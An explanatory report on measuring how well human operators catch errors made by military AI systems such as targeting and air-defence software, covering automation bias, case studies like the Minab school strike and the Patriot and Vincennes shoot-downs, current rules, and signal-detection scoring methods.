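# Measuring how well human operators monitor and judge military AI

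## What operators of military AI are asked to do, and how their checking fails

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence reports, classify aircraft, steer drones and propose targets. All of these systems make mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a human operator whose task is to notice them. An operator is anyone, of any rank, who supervises a military AI system or decides whether to act on its output. The operator and the system together form a human-machine team. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) uses this term for people working with software that has no physical form as well as for people working with robots, and says the software cases are the great majority.

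It is not very clear how well operators do this checking. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the evidence on how militaries interact with AI as limited.

### Three jobs

Many operators work with a decision-support system, which is software that gives a person a recommendation, ranking or classification to accept or reject. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical case in which the software recommends targets. Analysts ask it for targets in an area. It combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by civilians who have noticed troops moving, and it returns a ranked list. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage, meaning the expected harm to civilians and civilian buildings. An analyst picks a target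 and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks again for options that use only aircraft and weapons already in place, and the new option involves a bigger blast. The analyst's superior officer and a military lawyer must then weigh the chance of losing the target against the added risk to people nearby.

Someone can reject a recommendation at each of those steps, but the software had already selected the sites for discussion, so these checks don't cover any sites it left out.

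Other operators supervise a system that acts unless somebody stops it. Air defence is the standard case, because an incoming missile may leave no time to ask permission. An opinion article in War on the Rocks explains that automated air defences can complete an engagement without human intervention, but only within narrow limits that a person set beforehand. Supervising several drones at once can be similar work. In the "loyal wingman" concept, one pilot directs a handful of uncrewed aircraft that fly ahead to scout, jam radar, strike or draw fire. Inattention is more dangerous in this job than in reviewing a target list, because an air-defence missile launches if the supervisor drifts off, while a strike waits for the analyst.

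Another task is watching a feed for something that hardly ever happens. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began in 2017 because of this task. Analysts were searching drone footage frame by frame for objects that might appear for only a moment, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Software can do much of this searching, but a person still has to watch for the rare case that the software gets wrong.

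An operator is "in the loop" when the machine cannot act until the operator approves, as with the target list, and "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself but the operator can step in, as with air defence. Both phrases describe the operator's place in a procedure, but an operator can hold that place without the time or information to disagree. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made this objection at a congressional hearing in September 2026, telling lawmakers, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

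A 2023 US Defense Department directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive does not cover decision-support systems, even those that recommend targets.

### What is in service in 2026

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir developed for Project Maven. It uses satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to pick out possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). A Palantir executive told Congress in 2024 that it had "tens of thousands" of users. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting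 work with 20 people that had needed 2,000 in 2003. This leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

In a letter of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, a status that brings stable long-term funding. The letter also moved oversight of Maven from the agency that handles satellite imagery to the Pentagon's central AI office. Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, reported that the Army had announced it would build Maven into its training and education.

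The largest test so far is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. Public accounts of AI's role in the war combine official and anonymous statements, and it helps to distinguish the two.

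Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that he did not identify any system. His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Bloomberg that AI did the initial screening of data so that human analysts could focus on higher-level analysis and verification. Hawkins declined to name the tools.

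The evidence for Maven's role in the war comes mostly from press reports. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) cites anonymous people familiar with the operations, who said that the military was using Maven and that Maven was running Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Washington Institute's analysis, by US Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, treats both points as settled, and there is little reason to doubt them, but Cooper and Hawkins did not say so in their on-record statements. The software may also have changed since, because around the start of the war the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave military contractors six months to stop working with it.

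Nobody outside the military knows how long operators spent on each target. The War on the Rocks article divides a day by a thousand strikes and gets roughly 86 seconds per decision. That figure assumes that one team made the decisions one after another, but many people can review targets in parallel, and they can start before the day of the strikes. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders said that human reviewers would normally look over a preselected target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But in O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, called the time for review "exceedingly small".

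Critics cite the school strike more than any other case. On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, puts the dead at 168 or more, while O'Connor gives 156; most were children. As of late November 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) summarises what officials familiar with the inquiry have told reporters about them. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Walls, separate entrances and a playground had appeared years earlier. An analyst reportedly noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

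None of this shows that an AI system chose to attack a school. Semafor's sources go further and blame people rather than AI, because a fixed site like this one would probably have come from a target list the military had compiled over decades. But they were describing how the process usually works, not what happened that day. Their account also fits the leaked one. If people did review the target, they let a wrong entry through, which is the failure that operators are there to prevent.

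Other armies use similar software. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, and Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and recommend actions. Early reports claimed Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think this was probably wrong, and that the controversy was more about how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. An operator can check every output carefully and still approve bad strikes if the rules require too little certainty.

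### Attentiveness and judgement

Checking a machine takes both attentiveness and judgement. Attentiveness is whether the operator is looking at and taking in what matters when it matters. Judgement is whether the operator accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones.

Suppose an air-defence system labels an airliner as an attacking aircraft. Anna, who is watching the track, sees the aircraft climbing along a civilian route but lets the label stand because the system has been right all week. Ben, at another console, would have overruled the label, but he is on the radio about a different aircraft and never sees it. The system's log would show a wrong label and no objection in both cases, although Anna's failure was in judgement and Ben's was in monitoring. Relieving Ben of radio duty might have let him catch the error, but it would not have improved Anna's judgement.

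### How checking goes wrong

Anna's mistake is an example of automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants or ignoring plain evidence against it. An operator who trusts a very accurate system will sometimes be wrong along with it, so one such miss does not prove bias.

One of the two forms of automation bias is the error of commission, in which an operator follows wrong advice. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile as their military example. They trace the problem to the Army's training and procedures, which favoured the system over the crew.

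An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. The Minab strike may be an example. Central Command staff apparently expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to a Washington Post report retold in Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. If so, they took the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence had been checked. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The strike could also count as an error of commission, if Maven showed the site as military and staff accepted that. It is hard to tell which without the Pentagon's findings.

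Algorithm aversion is the reverse mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have given a better result. The usual military example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong conclusion instead.

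Military planners worry more about automation bias than about aversion, partly because today's AI tends to produce errors that look plausible, but aversion can kill just as many people. An operator can be free of both, so getting rid of one need not produce the other. But a commander cannot fix automation bias simply by telling operators to be suspicious, because an operator who rejects everything will catch every error and also reject every correct warning.

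Ben's trouble was with attention, and one cause of lapses in attention is time spent watching. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection, or the rise in response time, as a person keeps watching for rare events. For example, an analyst watching a drone feed of an empty road would spot a man burying something at the roadside in the first few minutes. After an hour or two of nothing, she may spot him late or miss him, though her eyesight and training haven't changed. This can happen without any AI. Automation can add a separate problem, because people who trust a system also tend to monitor it less, and that can happen as easily at the start of a shift as at the end.

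Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. A story from the September hearing shows why understanding what a scene means is important. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, an American squad leader named Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were brothers of a bridegroom, and they were shooting to celebrate the wedding. Software that labelled the scene "two men, one vehicle, one machine gun" would have been correct in every detail, but an operator who knew only that could easily have approved a strike.

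The same problem is harder for an operator supervising several drones. Because the drones fly themselves, when one behaves oddly the operator may know where it is but not what it was doing or why. She has to work that out before she can decide whether to stop it.

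## The case for measuring operators as well as machines

An armed force can test an AI system thoroughly and still not know how much harm its mistakes will do, because that also depends on how many of those mistakes the operator stops.

Suppose a decision-support system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong, so the machine's error rate is 5%. The operator's catch rate is the share of those wrong recommendations that she rejects. With a catch rate of 90%, she stops 45 and lets 5 through. With a catch rate of 40%, she stops 20 and lets 30 through. In general:

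errors let through = recommendations × machine's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an operator catches 40% of the machine's mistakes, and the commander wants to cut uncaught mistakes to 5 per 1,000 recommendations by improving only the software. The operator misses 60% of mistakes, so the machine could make only about 8 per 1,000 (5 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 8.3). Its error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%. Raising the operator's catch rate to 90% would also leave 5 uncaught mistakes, and it isn't obvious that this would be harder.

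A test of the machine alone can't distinguish these two teams. Both use the same software, which would get the same 5% wrong in each test, but one team lets through six times as many errors as the other.

The formula oversimplifies by treating the catch rate as fixed, when people tend to watch a machine less closely once they trust it. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried the company's Autopilot driver-assistance software and praised it in an email. He also admitted that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Kahn and colleagues recount this in their study of automation bias and note that it happened in the weeks before the first fatal American accident involving Autopilot. McNeill presumably knew more about the software's limits than most drivers.

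One anecdote about a car doesn't prove much, but the same thing could easily happen with a targeting system. If an upgrade cut the machine's errors from 50 to 10 per 1,000, but the operator relaxed so much that her catch rate fell from 90% to 40%, 6 errors per 1,000 would get through, up from 5 before the upgrade.

The formula also leaves out any targets the software never listed and the 950 correct recommendations, some of which the operator may reject. A fair score has to count at least those wrong rejections.

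A force that doesn't measure its operators' performance still makes assumptions about it. MCAS, flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, could push the aircraft's nose down, and Boeing rated the danger of a malfunction partly on assumptions about how pilots would respond. After two fatal crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots' responses on three flights differed and did not match those assumptions, according to Kahn and colleagues. These were professional pilots with far more training than most people who use new software. A military that promises "a human will check it" is making the same kind of assumption, which is a guess if it has not measured how often its operators catch errors.

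### Patriot and the *Vincennes*

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS can do nearly the same things. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to intercept them, and in their most automatic mode both fire unless a person halts the engagement. But Kahn and colleagues found that the Navy, unlike the Army, tended to favor the crew's decisions over the system's.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot twice misclassified coalition aircraft, and the resulting shoot-downs killed three people. (In a third friendly-fire incident, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site.) In some of these incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to confirm the engagement, and someone confirmed it on a track that the system had misidentified.

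The crews had reasons to trust the system. Patriot had done well in the 1991 Gulf War, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq War. It concluded that a series of human and machine failures had caused the incidents, and criticised Patriot's displays, software and protocols as well as how the Army operated the system.

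In 1988 the AEGIS system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was a military aircraft and was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, there had been intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier.

To illustrate the Navy's attitude, Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual. According to the manual, the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty, and if time is short and no correct reply comes back, sailors must assume that the contact is an enemy. The manual dates from 1991, so it can't explain what the crew did three years earlier. But it shows that distrusting a machine isn't always the cautious choice, because a sailor who doubts this equipment ends up treating an unidentified aircraft as hostile.

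AEGIS worked on the *Vincennes*, so testing it alone would have missed the problem. Testing Patriot alone might have revealed that it misclassified aircraft, but not that crews would go along with its errors. We can't estimate from these three shoot-downs how often crews made either mistake, since people study these cases because they ended badly. But a commander can't just ask whether a crew trusts its system, because the Patriot crews trusted theirs when it was wrong and the *Vincennes* crew disregarded theirs when it was right.

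### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a false intelligence report claimed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) disclosed the episode on CNN on 18 September.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's story. An analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and circulated the report.

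Unnamed officials, not the analyst, caught the mistake shortly before the planned boarding, when military aircraft were already in the air. They looked at the report more closely and discovered that AI had helped produce it. Ynet does not explain what made them look again.

All of this comes from anonymous sources. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four of them described the move to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* reports that a defence official later declined to discuss specific intelligence reports but said the department was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

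If the account is right, people did stop the error, but very late. The analyst was best placed to catch it and missed it twice, first when the chatbot answered and again when turning that answer into a report. The officials who received the report were operators too, since they had to decide whether to act on the AI's output. They didn't know this because the report looked like any other intelligence report, and decision-makers are used to relying on those.

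Adding more reviewers may not make up for a weak operator, because each reviewer may be less likely to spot an error than the one before. Suppose an analyst lets through 30 errors out of 50. If a second reviewer catches half of those, 15 are left, and a third who also catches half would leave 7 or 8. But if the analyst's software has rewritten a mistaken guess in the language of an official report, the next reader has less chance of noticing it. The only way to know what the second reviewer adds is to measure him on the material that reaches him.

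### What the rules require

Officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before the military acts on it. Rules and draft rules exist for AI weapons, and one international declaration covers military AI in general, but none of them appears to require a measured level of operator performance.

The US directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, dates from 2023, and Military Times still described it as the Pentagon's requirement in September 2026. It requires that weapons leave room for "appropriate" human judgement and go through realistic testing, and that their operators be trained. But "appropriate" sets no numerical standard, and a weapon can leave room for judgement even if its operators judge badly every time. The directive also doesn't cover decision-support systems, so it would not have applied to the chatbot in the Chinese ship case.

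The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is broader, covering military AI of all kinds. The United States launched this non-binding statement in 2023, and dozens of other countries have endorsed it. Under provision G, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what the systems can and can't do, so that they make judgements that fit the situation and the risk of automation bias is reduced. This provision comes closest to the problem because it mentions automation bias explicitly. However, a state could follow it by running a course for its operators and never checking whether they performed better afterwards.

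The third text comes from UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report sets out elements for an international instrument but leaves open whether it should be legally binding.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft of that report in detail, though the final wording may differ. According to the paper, one paragraph of the draft required human judgement and control and listed four sets of practical measures for achieving it. Others required testing, including in realistic and varied conditions, and said that the weapon had to identify, select and engage targets predictably and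 reliably enough. The testing the ICRC describes is of the weapon. The ICRC mentions no minimum score for the operator and doesn't propose adding one.

Earlier drafts had the same gap. The experts' draft from December 2025, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is about as open-ended as the American phrase. It also included measures to help users understand how a weapon works, which the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) as a key component of human control. But an operator can understand a system and still miss its mistakes when she is tired or busy.

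Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) criticised the draft for listing criteria for human judgement without clearly banning weapons that make such judgement impossible. It also objected that the drafters had cut a line requiring a weapon's effects to be predictable and explainable "to those responsible for their use". By July the draft again required predictability and explainability, according to the ICRC, but the ICRC's summary does not specify to whom. This matters for operators because a system may be explainable to an engineer who has a week to study it but not to the person at the console.

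Governments also disagree about how much the human-judgement language commits them to. In a United Nations transcript, a delegate apparently speaking for Türkiye insisted that the language creates no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law.

At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The countries did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The instrument could still include provisions on operator performance, but for now a military that wants to measure its operators will have to do so on its own initiative.

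### Objections

One worry is that measuring operators would shift blame from designers to operators. Witnesses raised a related concern in September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. They warned that AI can influence the decisions leading to a strike while an individual remains formally responsible for the final call, Military Times reported. If that individual also has a catch rate on file, the manufacturer can cite it to argue that the operator should have noticed the software's mistake.

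People have been unfairly blamed for a machine's errors before. The UK Post Office prosecuted 736 people who ran its local branches because the faulty accounting system they used made it look as if they had stolen money. The software wasn't AI, but Kahn and colleagues treat the scandal as a case of automation bias because the Post Office believed the system despite a great deal of evidence against it.

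But people can blame operators without measuring anything, and careful study of what operators do can also help them by leading to changes in the machine. When American road-safety regulators examined nearly a thousand Tesla crashes, they found that drivers had misused Autopilot in ways the company could have foreseen, and that its design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. These findings led Tesla to recall two million cars in December 2023 and change the software. It isn't clear how well the changes worked, and the regulators opened a new investigation in April 2024.

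The same reasoning applies to a military team. Suppose twenty operators see the same wrong recommendation. If only one fails to notice the error, she may need more training, but if eighteen do, the problem is probably the display, the procedure or the time they had. An inquiry after an accident can't make this comparison, because it can only examine the operator who happened to be on duty. So measurement can protect operators from blame if the force measures many of them and looks for common causes. The objection is right if the force only uses the scores to discipline individuals.

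A good operator score could still become an excuse for a bad system. Suppose the operator with the 90% catch rate works with a machine that is wrong 30% of the time. Of 1,000 recommendations, 300 are now wrong and she lets 30 through, as many as the operator with the 40% catch rate did with the better machine. A contractor could advertise her 90% catch rate without disclosing the machine's error rate.

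A force should publish the machine's error rate, the operator's catch rate and the number of errors that get past both, and it should set a limit on the machine's errors that no operator score can relax. The catch rate should apply only to the version of the system that the force tested. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that small changes in the input to a statistical AI system can produce very different outputs. An operator who is good at spotting the errors of one version may not recognise those of a later one.

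This answer doesn't work when the rules themselves are the problem. At the hearing, Anna Mysyshyn considered a system built on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, and said that AI would not correct that premise. An operator scored against it wouldn't correct it either, and could get a perfect score by approving everyone who fitted the profile and rejecting everyone else. Steven Feldstein made a similar point about commanders who decide in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable. Measuring operators shows whether they apply a standard well, but someone else has to judge the standard itself.

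Speed is a harder problem. Mysyshyn said that in many scenarios the person making the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system, and that in Ukraine AI had cut decision times from hours to minutes. An incoming ballistic missile leaves even less time. If nobody could catch a mistake that fast, measuring how well people do it seems pointless.

However, "nobody could catch a mistake that fast" is a claim about the catch rate, and a force can test it. If the catch rate is close to zero, nearly all 50 errors will get through, and the machine's error rate must fall to about 0.5% to let through only 5. It would help the force to know this before buying the machine, because without the measurement it would probably go on counting the approval button as a safeguard. Mysyshyn herself wanted testing to include realistic time pressure and whether operators can interrupt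 the system, so she seems to think such tests are worth doing.

Much of the work isn't this fast. In the Chinese ship case, the military had time to plan a boarding and launch aircraft, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the analyst had only seconds to check the chatbot's answer. According to Ynet, veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI is increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. But that pressure comes from their own organisation, which can give them more time.

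The objection is strongest for automatic air defence in the last seconds before an interception, when measuring the final approval may show only that the operator pressed the button. It would make more sense to measure earlier decisions. A crew that can't assess a missile track in a few seconds can still work out an hour beforehand whether airliners will cross the area and whether to switch on automatic mode.

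## Deciding what counts as good checking, and how to score it

Before collecting any data, the force should decide whose catches to count, how to establish which outputs were wrong, and what to compare the catch rate with. A catch rate means little without these decisions, and if the force makes them afterwards, it will be tempted to choose whichever definition makes the crew or the software look good.

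### What to settle in advance

*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) advises Pentagon testers to score the human-machine team as a whole as well as each person and machine in it. The briefing comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the US government. In one of its examples, a drone finds survivors in a collapsed building, a robot pulls them out and a medic treats them. If everyone survives, the mission was a success, but the drone may have skipped half the building and found everyone by luck. Similarly, a group of analysts who approved no bad strikes last month may include one who approves every proposed strike.

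The force also needs ground truth, the established facts against which it scores each output. If software labels a vehicle a missile launcher, a clearer photograph taken the next day might settle the matter, but often nothing will. Someone has to decide whether to score the operator against the facts or against the evidence she had. If a recommendation relies on a forged document that nobody could have recognised at the time, an operator who accepts it has missed an error but hasn't judged badly. Scoring against the facts measures how many errors get through, while scoring against the evidence is fairer to her.

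Whether an output counts as an error sometimes depends partly on a value judgment. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, point out that testing whether people notice unfair outputs requires choosing a standard of fairness first. Similarly, before anyone could mark an operator wrong for approving a recommended strike that would kill too many civilians, commanders and lawyers would have to agree on what "too many" means.

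Finally, testers need to compare the team with a baseline, such as the machine alone or the unaided person. The unaided person matters because a team can do worse than its human members would without AI, according to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds another benchmark, the best result possible from combining the person's own answers with the machine's. This can protect operators from unfair criticism. If an analyst and the software both misread the same camouflaged vehicles, she couldn't have corrected the mistake by weighing the two answers more carefully.

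### Four possible outcomes

Each output is correct or wrong, and the operator either accepts or rejects it.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is correct** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **AI output is wrong** | Missed error | Caught error |

The catch rate comes from the bottom row of this table. The top row gives the false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the operator rejects.

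A simpler score would be plain accuracy, the share of all outputs that the operator handled correctly. But if 5% of outputs are wrong, an operator who approves all 1,000 without reading them handles 950 correctly and scores 95%. Compare two operators who do read them:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught errors (of 50) | 45 | 30 |
| Missed errors | 5 | 20 |
| False rejections (of 950) | 190 | 19 |
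| Correct acceptances | 760 | 931 |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 96.1% |

By this measure, A does far worse than someone who never looked at the screen, although she stops 45 errors that such a person would let through. B scores only about one point higher than he would by not looking.

Accuracy is misleading here because it treats a missed error and a false rejection as equally bad. A misses 15 fewer errors than B but makes 171 more false rejections, so her record is better if a missed error is more than about 11 times as bad as a false rejection (171 ÷ 15 = 11.4). If each false rejection sends a proposed target back for a ten-minute recheck, the extra 171 would take 28.5 hours of work, which seems well worth doing to stop 15 strikes on the wrong targets.

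False rejections can do serious harm, though. The crew of the *Vincennes* made one before they shot down the airliner. The force therefore has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error, and it may need different weights for different outputs, since labelling an airliner hostile and labelling a bomber civilian have very different consequences. Officers may dislike putting numbers on such things, but using plain accuracy already gives the two errors equal weight.

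### Separating skill from caution

Operators A and B may differ in how well they can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and in how suspicious they have to be before they reject an output. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology for scoring decisions made on uncertain evidence, measures these separately. Langer and colleagues propose using it for human oversight of AI, with an error in the output as the signal the person has to detect.

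The theory assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the operator. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some of them look fine and some correct ones look odd, so the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. An operator with a d′ of zero can't tell them apart at all. The threshold, or c, is the level of suspicion at which the operator starts rejecting. It is zero halfway between the two averages, negative for someone who rejects readily and positive for someone who is reluctant to. The formulas are:

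d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(catch rate) + z(false-rejection rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% about −1. A's catch rate of 90% becomes 1.28 and her false-rejection rate of 20% becomes −0.84. Her d′ is 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.1, and her c is −0.5 × (1.28 − 0.84), or about −0.2. B's rates of 60% and 2% become 0.25 and −2.05, so his d′ is about 2.3 and his c is about +0.9.

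So B is slightly better than A at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, but he lets through four times as many errors because he is too reluctant to reject outputs. If he lowered his threshold for rejection until he caught 45 errors, as A does, he would wrongly reject about 145 correct outputs, compared with her 190. With only 50 wrong outputs, the small difference in d′ could easily be due to chance, but the difference in c is too large to be explained that way.

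Whether B is too reluctant to reject outputs depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) and *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derive the best threshold from the harm or benefit of each outcome. An operator should reject an output when accepting it would do more harm on average than rejecting it. At an operator's threshold, the odds that an output is wrong are (50 ÷ 950) × e^(c × d′), which comes to about 1 to 30 for A and 1 to 2.4 for B. A therefore rejects anything with more than about a 3% chance of being wrong, while B waits until the chance is about 30%. B's threshold would be ideal if a missed error were only 2.4 times as bad as a false rejection. Few commanders would accept so low a ratio when a missed error means striking the wrong building and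 a false rejection means rechecking the right one.

A force can score a crew the same way, but the result depends on the crew's rule for rejecting an output. If A and B check each output separately and either can reject it, together they catch 48 of the 50 errors and wrongly reject about 205 correct outputs. If both have to agree before rejecting, they catch 27 errors and wrongly reject about 4 correct outputs. These figures assume that A's and B's mistakes are unrelated, which is optimistic for two people looking at the same display.

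These scores have two technical problems. First, z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so an operator who catches all five errors in a short test would get an infinite d′. The usual fix is to add half a case to each of the four cells. Second, researchers choose different signals. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as the success, instead of rejecting wrong advice. Scoring A's same decisions that way would leave her d′ unchanged but change her c from −0.2 to +0.2.

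An experiment on word puzzles illustrates why it is worth measuring the threshold separately. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. One group worked alone, and the others had help based on AI outputs that were right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but the three groups that saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present. A group that could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation showed no significant shift in threshold, but took longer over each puzzle than people who saw only a recommendation (48.5 seconds on average, against 28.9).

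Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", and add that participants who knew more about the task were just as prone to it. The participants were lay volunteers, so it isn't clear whether trained analysts would be too. They were also detecting whether a theme was present, not whether the AI was wrong, so the experiment didn't directly measure how readily people reject an AI's mistakes. Changing one's threshold can also be sensible. By the reasoning in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, a person should be readier to report a threat when a system has flagged one, and less ready when it hasn't. That would not obviously justify an overall shift in one direction, unless the recommendations leaned that way too.

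*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments on a task closer to an intelligence analyst's work, in which participants checked information that AI had extracted. Both the information they received beforehand and the design of the display affected how well they detected errors. An operator's d′ therefore depends partly on her briefing and her display, and a force should record both alongside the score.

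### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) defines over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that the person would solve more effectively alone. Under-reliance is the reverse, sticking to one's own answer when the machine's was better. By this definition, an operator who misses an error hasn't necessarily relied too much on the machine, because she might have made the same mistake without it.

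To apply these definitions to B, the force needs to know what he would have decided alone. Suppose each case is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a vehicle is a missile launcher, and B answers it before he sees the software's answer. His 1,000 cases might divide up like this:

| B's first answer | Software's answer | B's final answer | Cases | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 30 | Correct self-reliance |
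| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 81 | Correct reliance on AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 19 | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Can't tell |
| Right | Right | Right | 850 | Can't tell |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses essentially this classification. The last two rows don't count because B and the software agreed from the start, so nobody can tell whether the software influenced him.

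Researchers use the other rows to calculate two rates. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who was initially right keeps their answer when the AI's advice is wrong. B's rate is 30 out of 42, or 71%. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who was initially wrong switches to the AI's correct answer. B's rate is 81 out of 100, or 81%.

B would have got 892 cases right alone, the software got 950 right, and the two together got 961. B is better off with the software overall, but on the 50 cases where it was wrong, it led him to abandon 12 correct answers, so he got 30 right instead of 42. A force that looked only for over-reliance might wrongly conclude that it should take the software away.

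Researchers don't agree on these definitions. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Ten used an older definition that counts every accepted error as over-reliance, whatever the person first thought, so all 20 of B's missed errors would count. Another ten counted only cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, which leaves 12 of B's 20. The remaining two classified reliance by whether the AI's influence helped or hurt, which would make B's 81 good switches "beneficial over-reliance". Someone comparing two studies could easily think the operators differed when only the definitions did.

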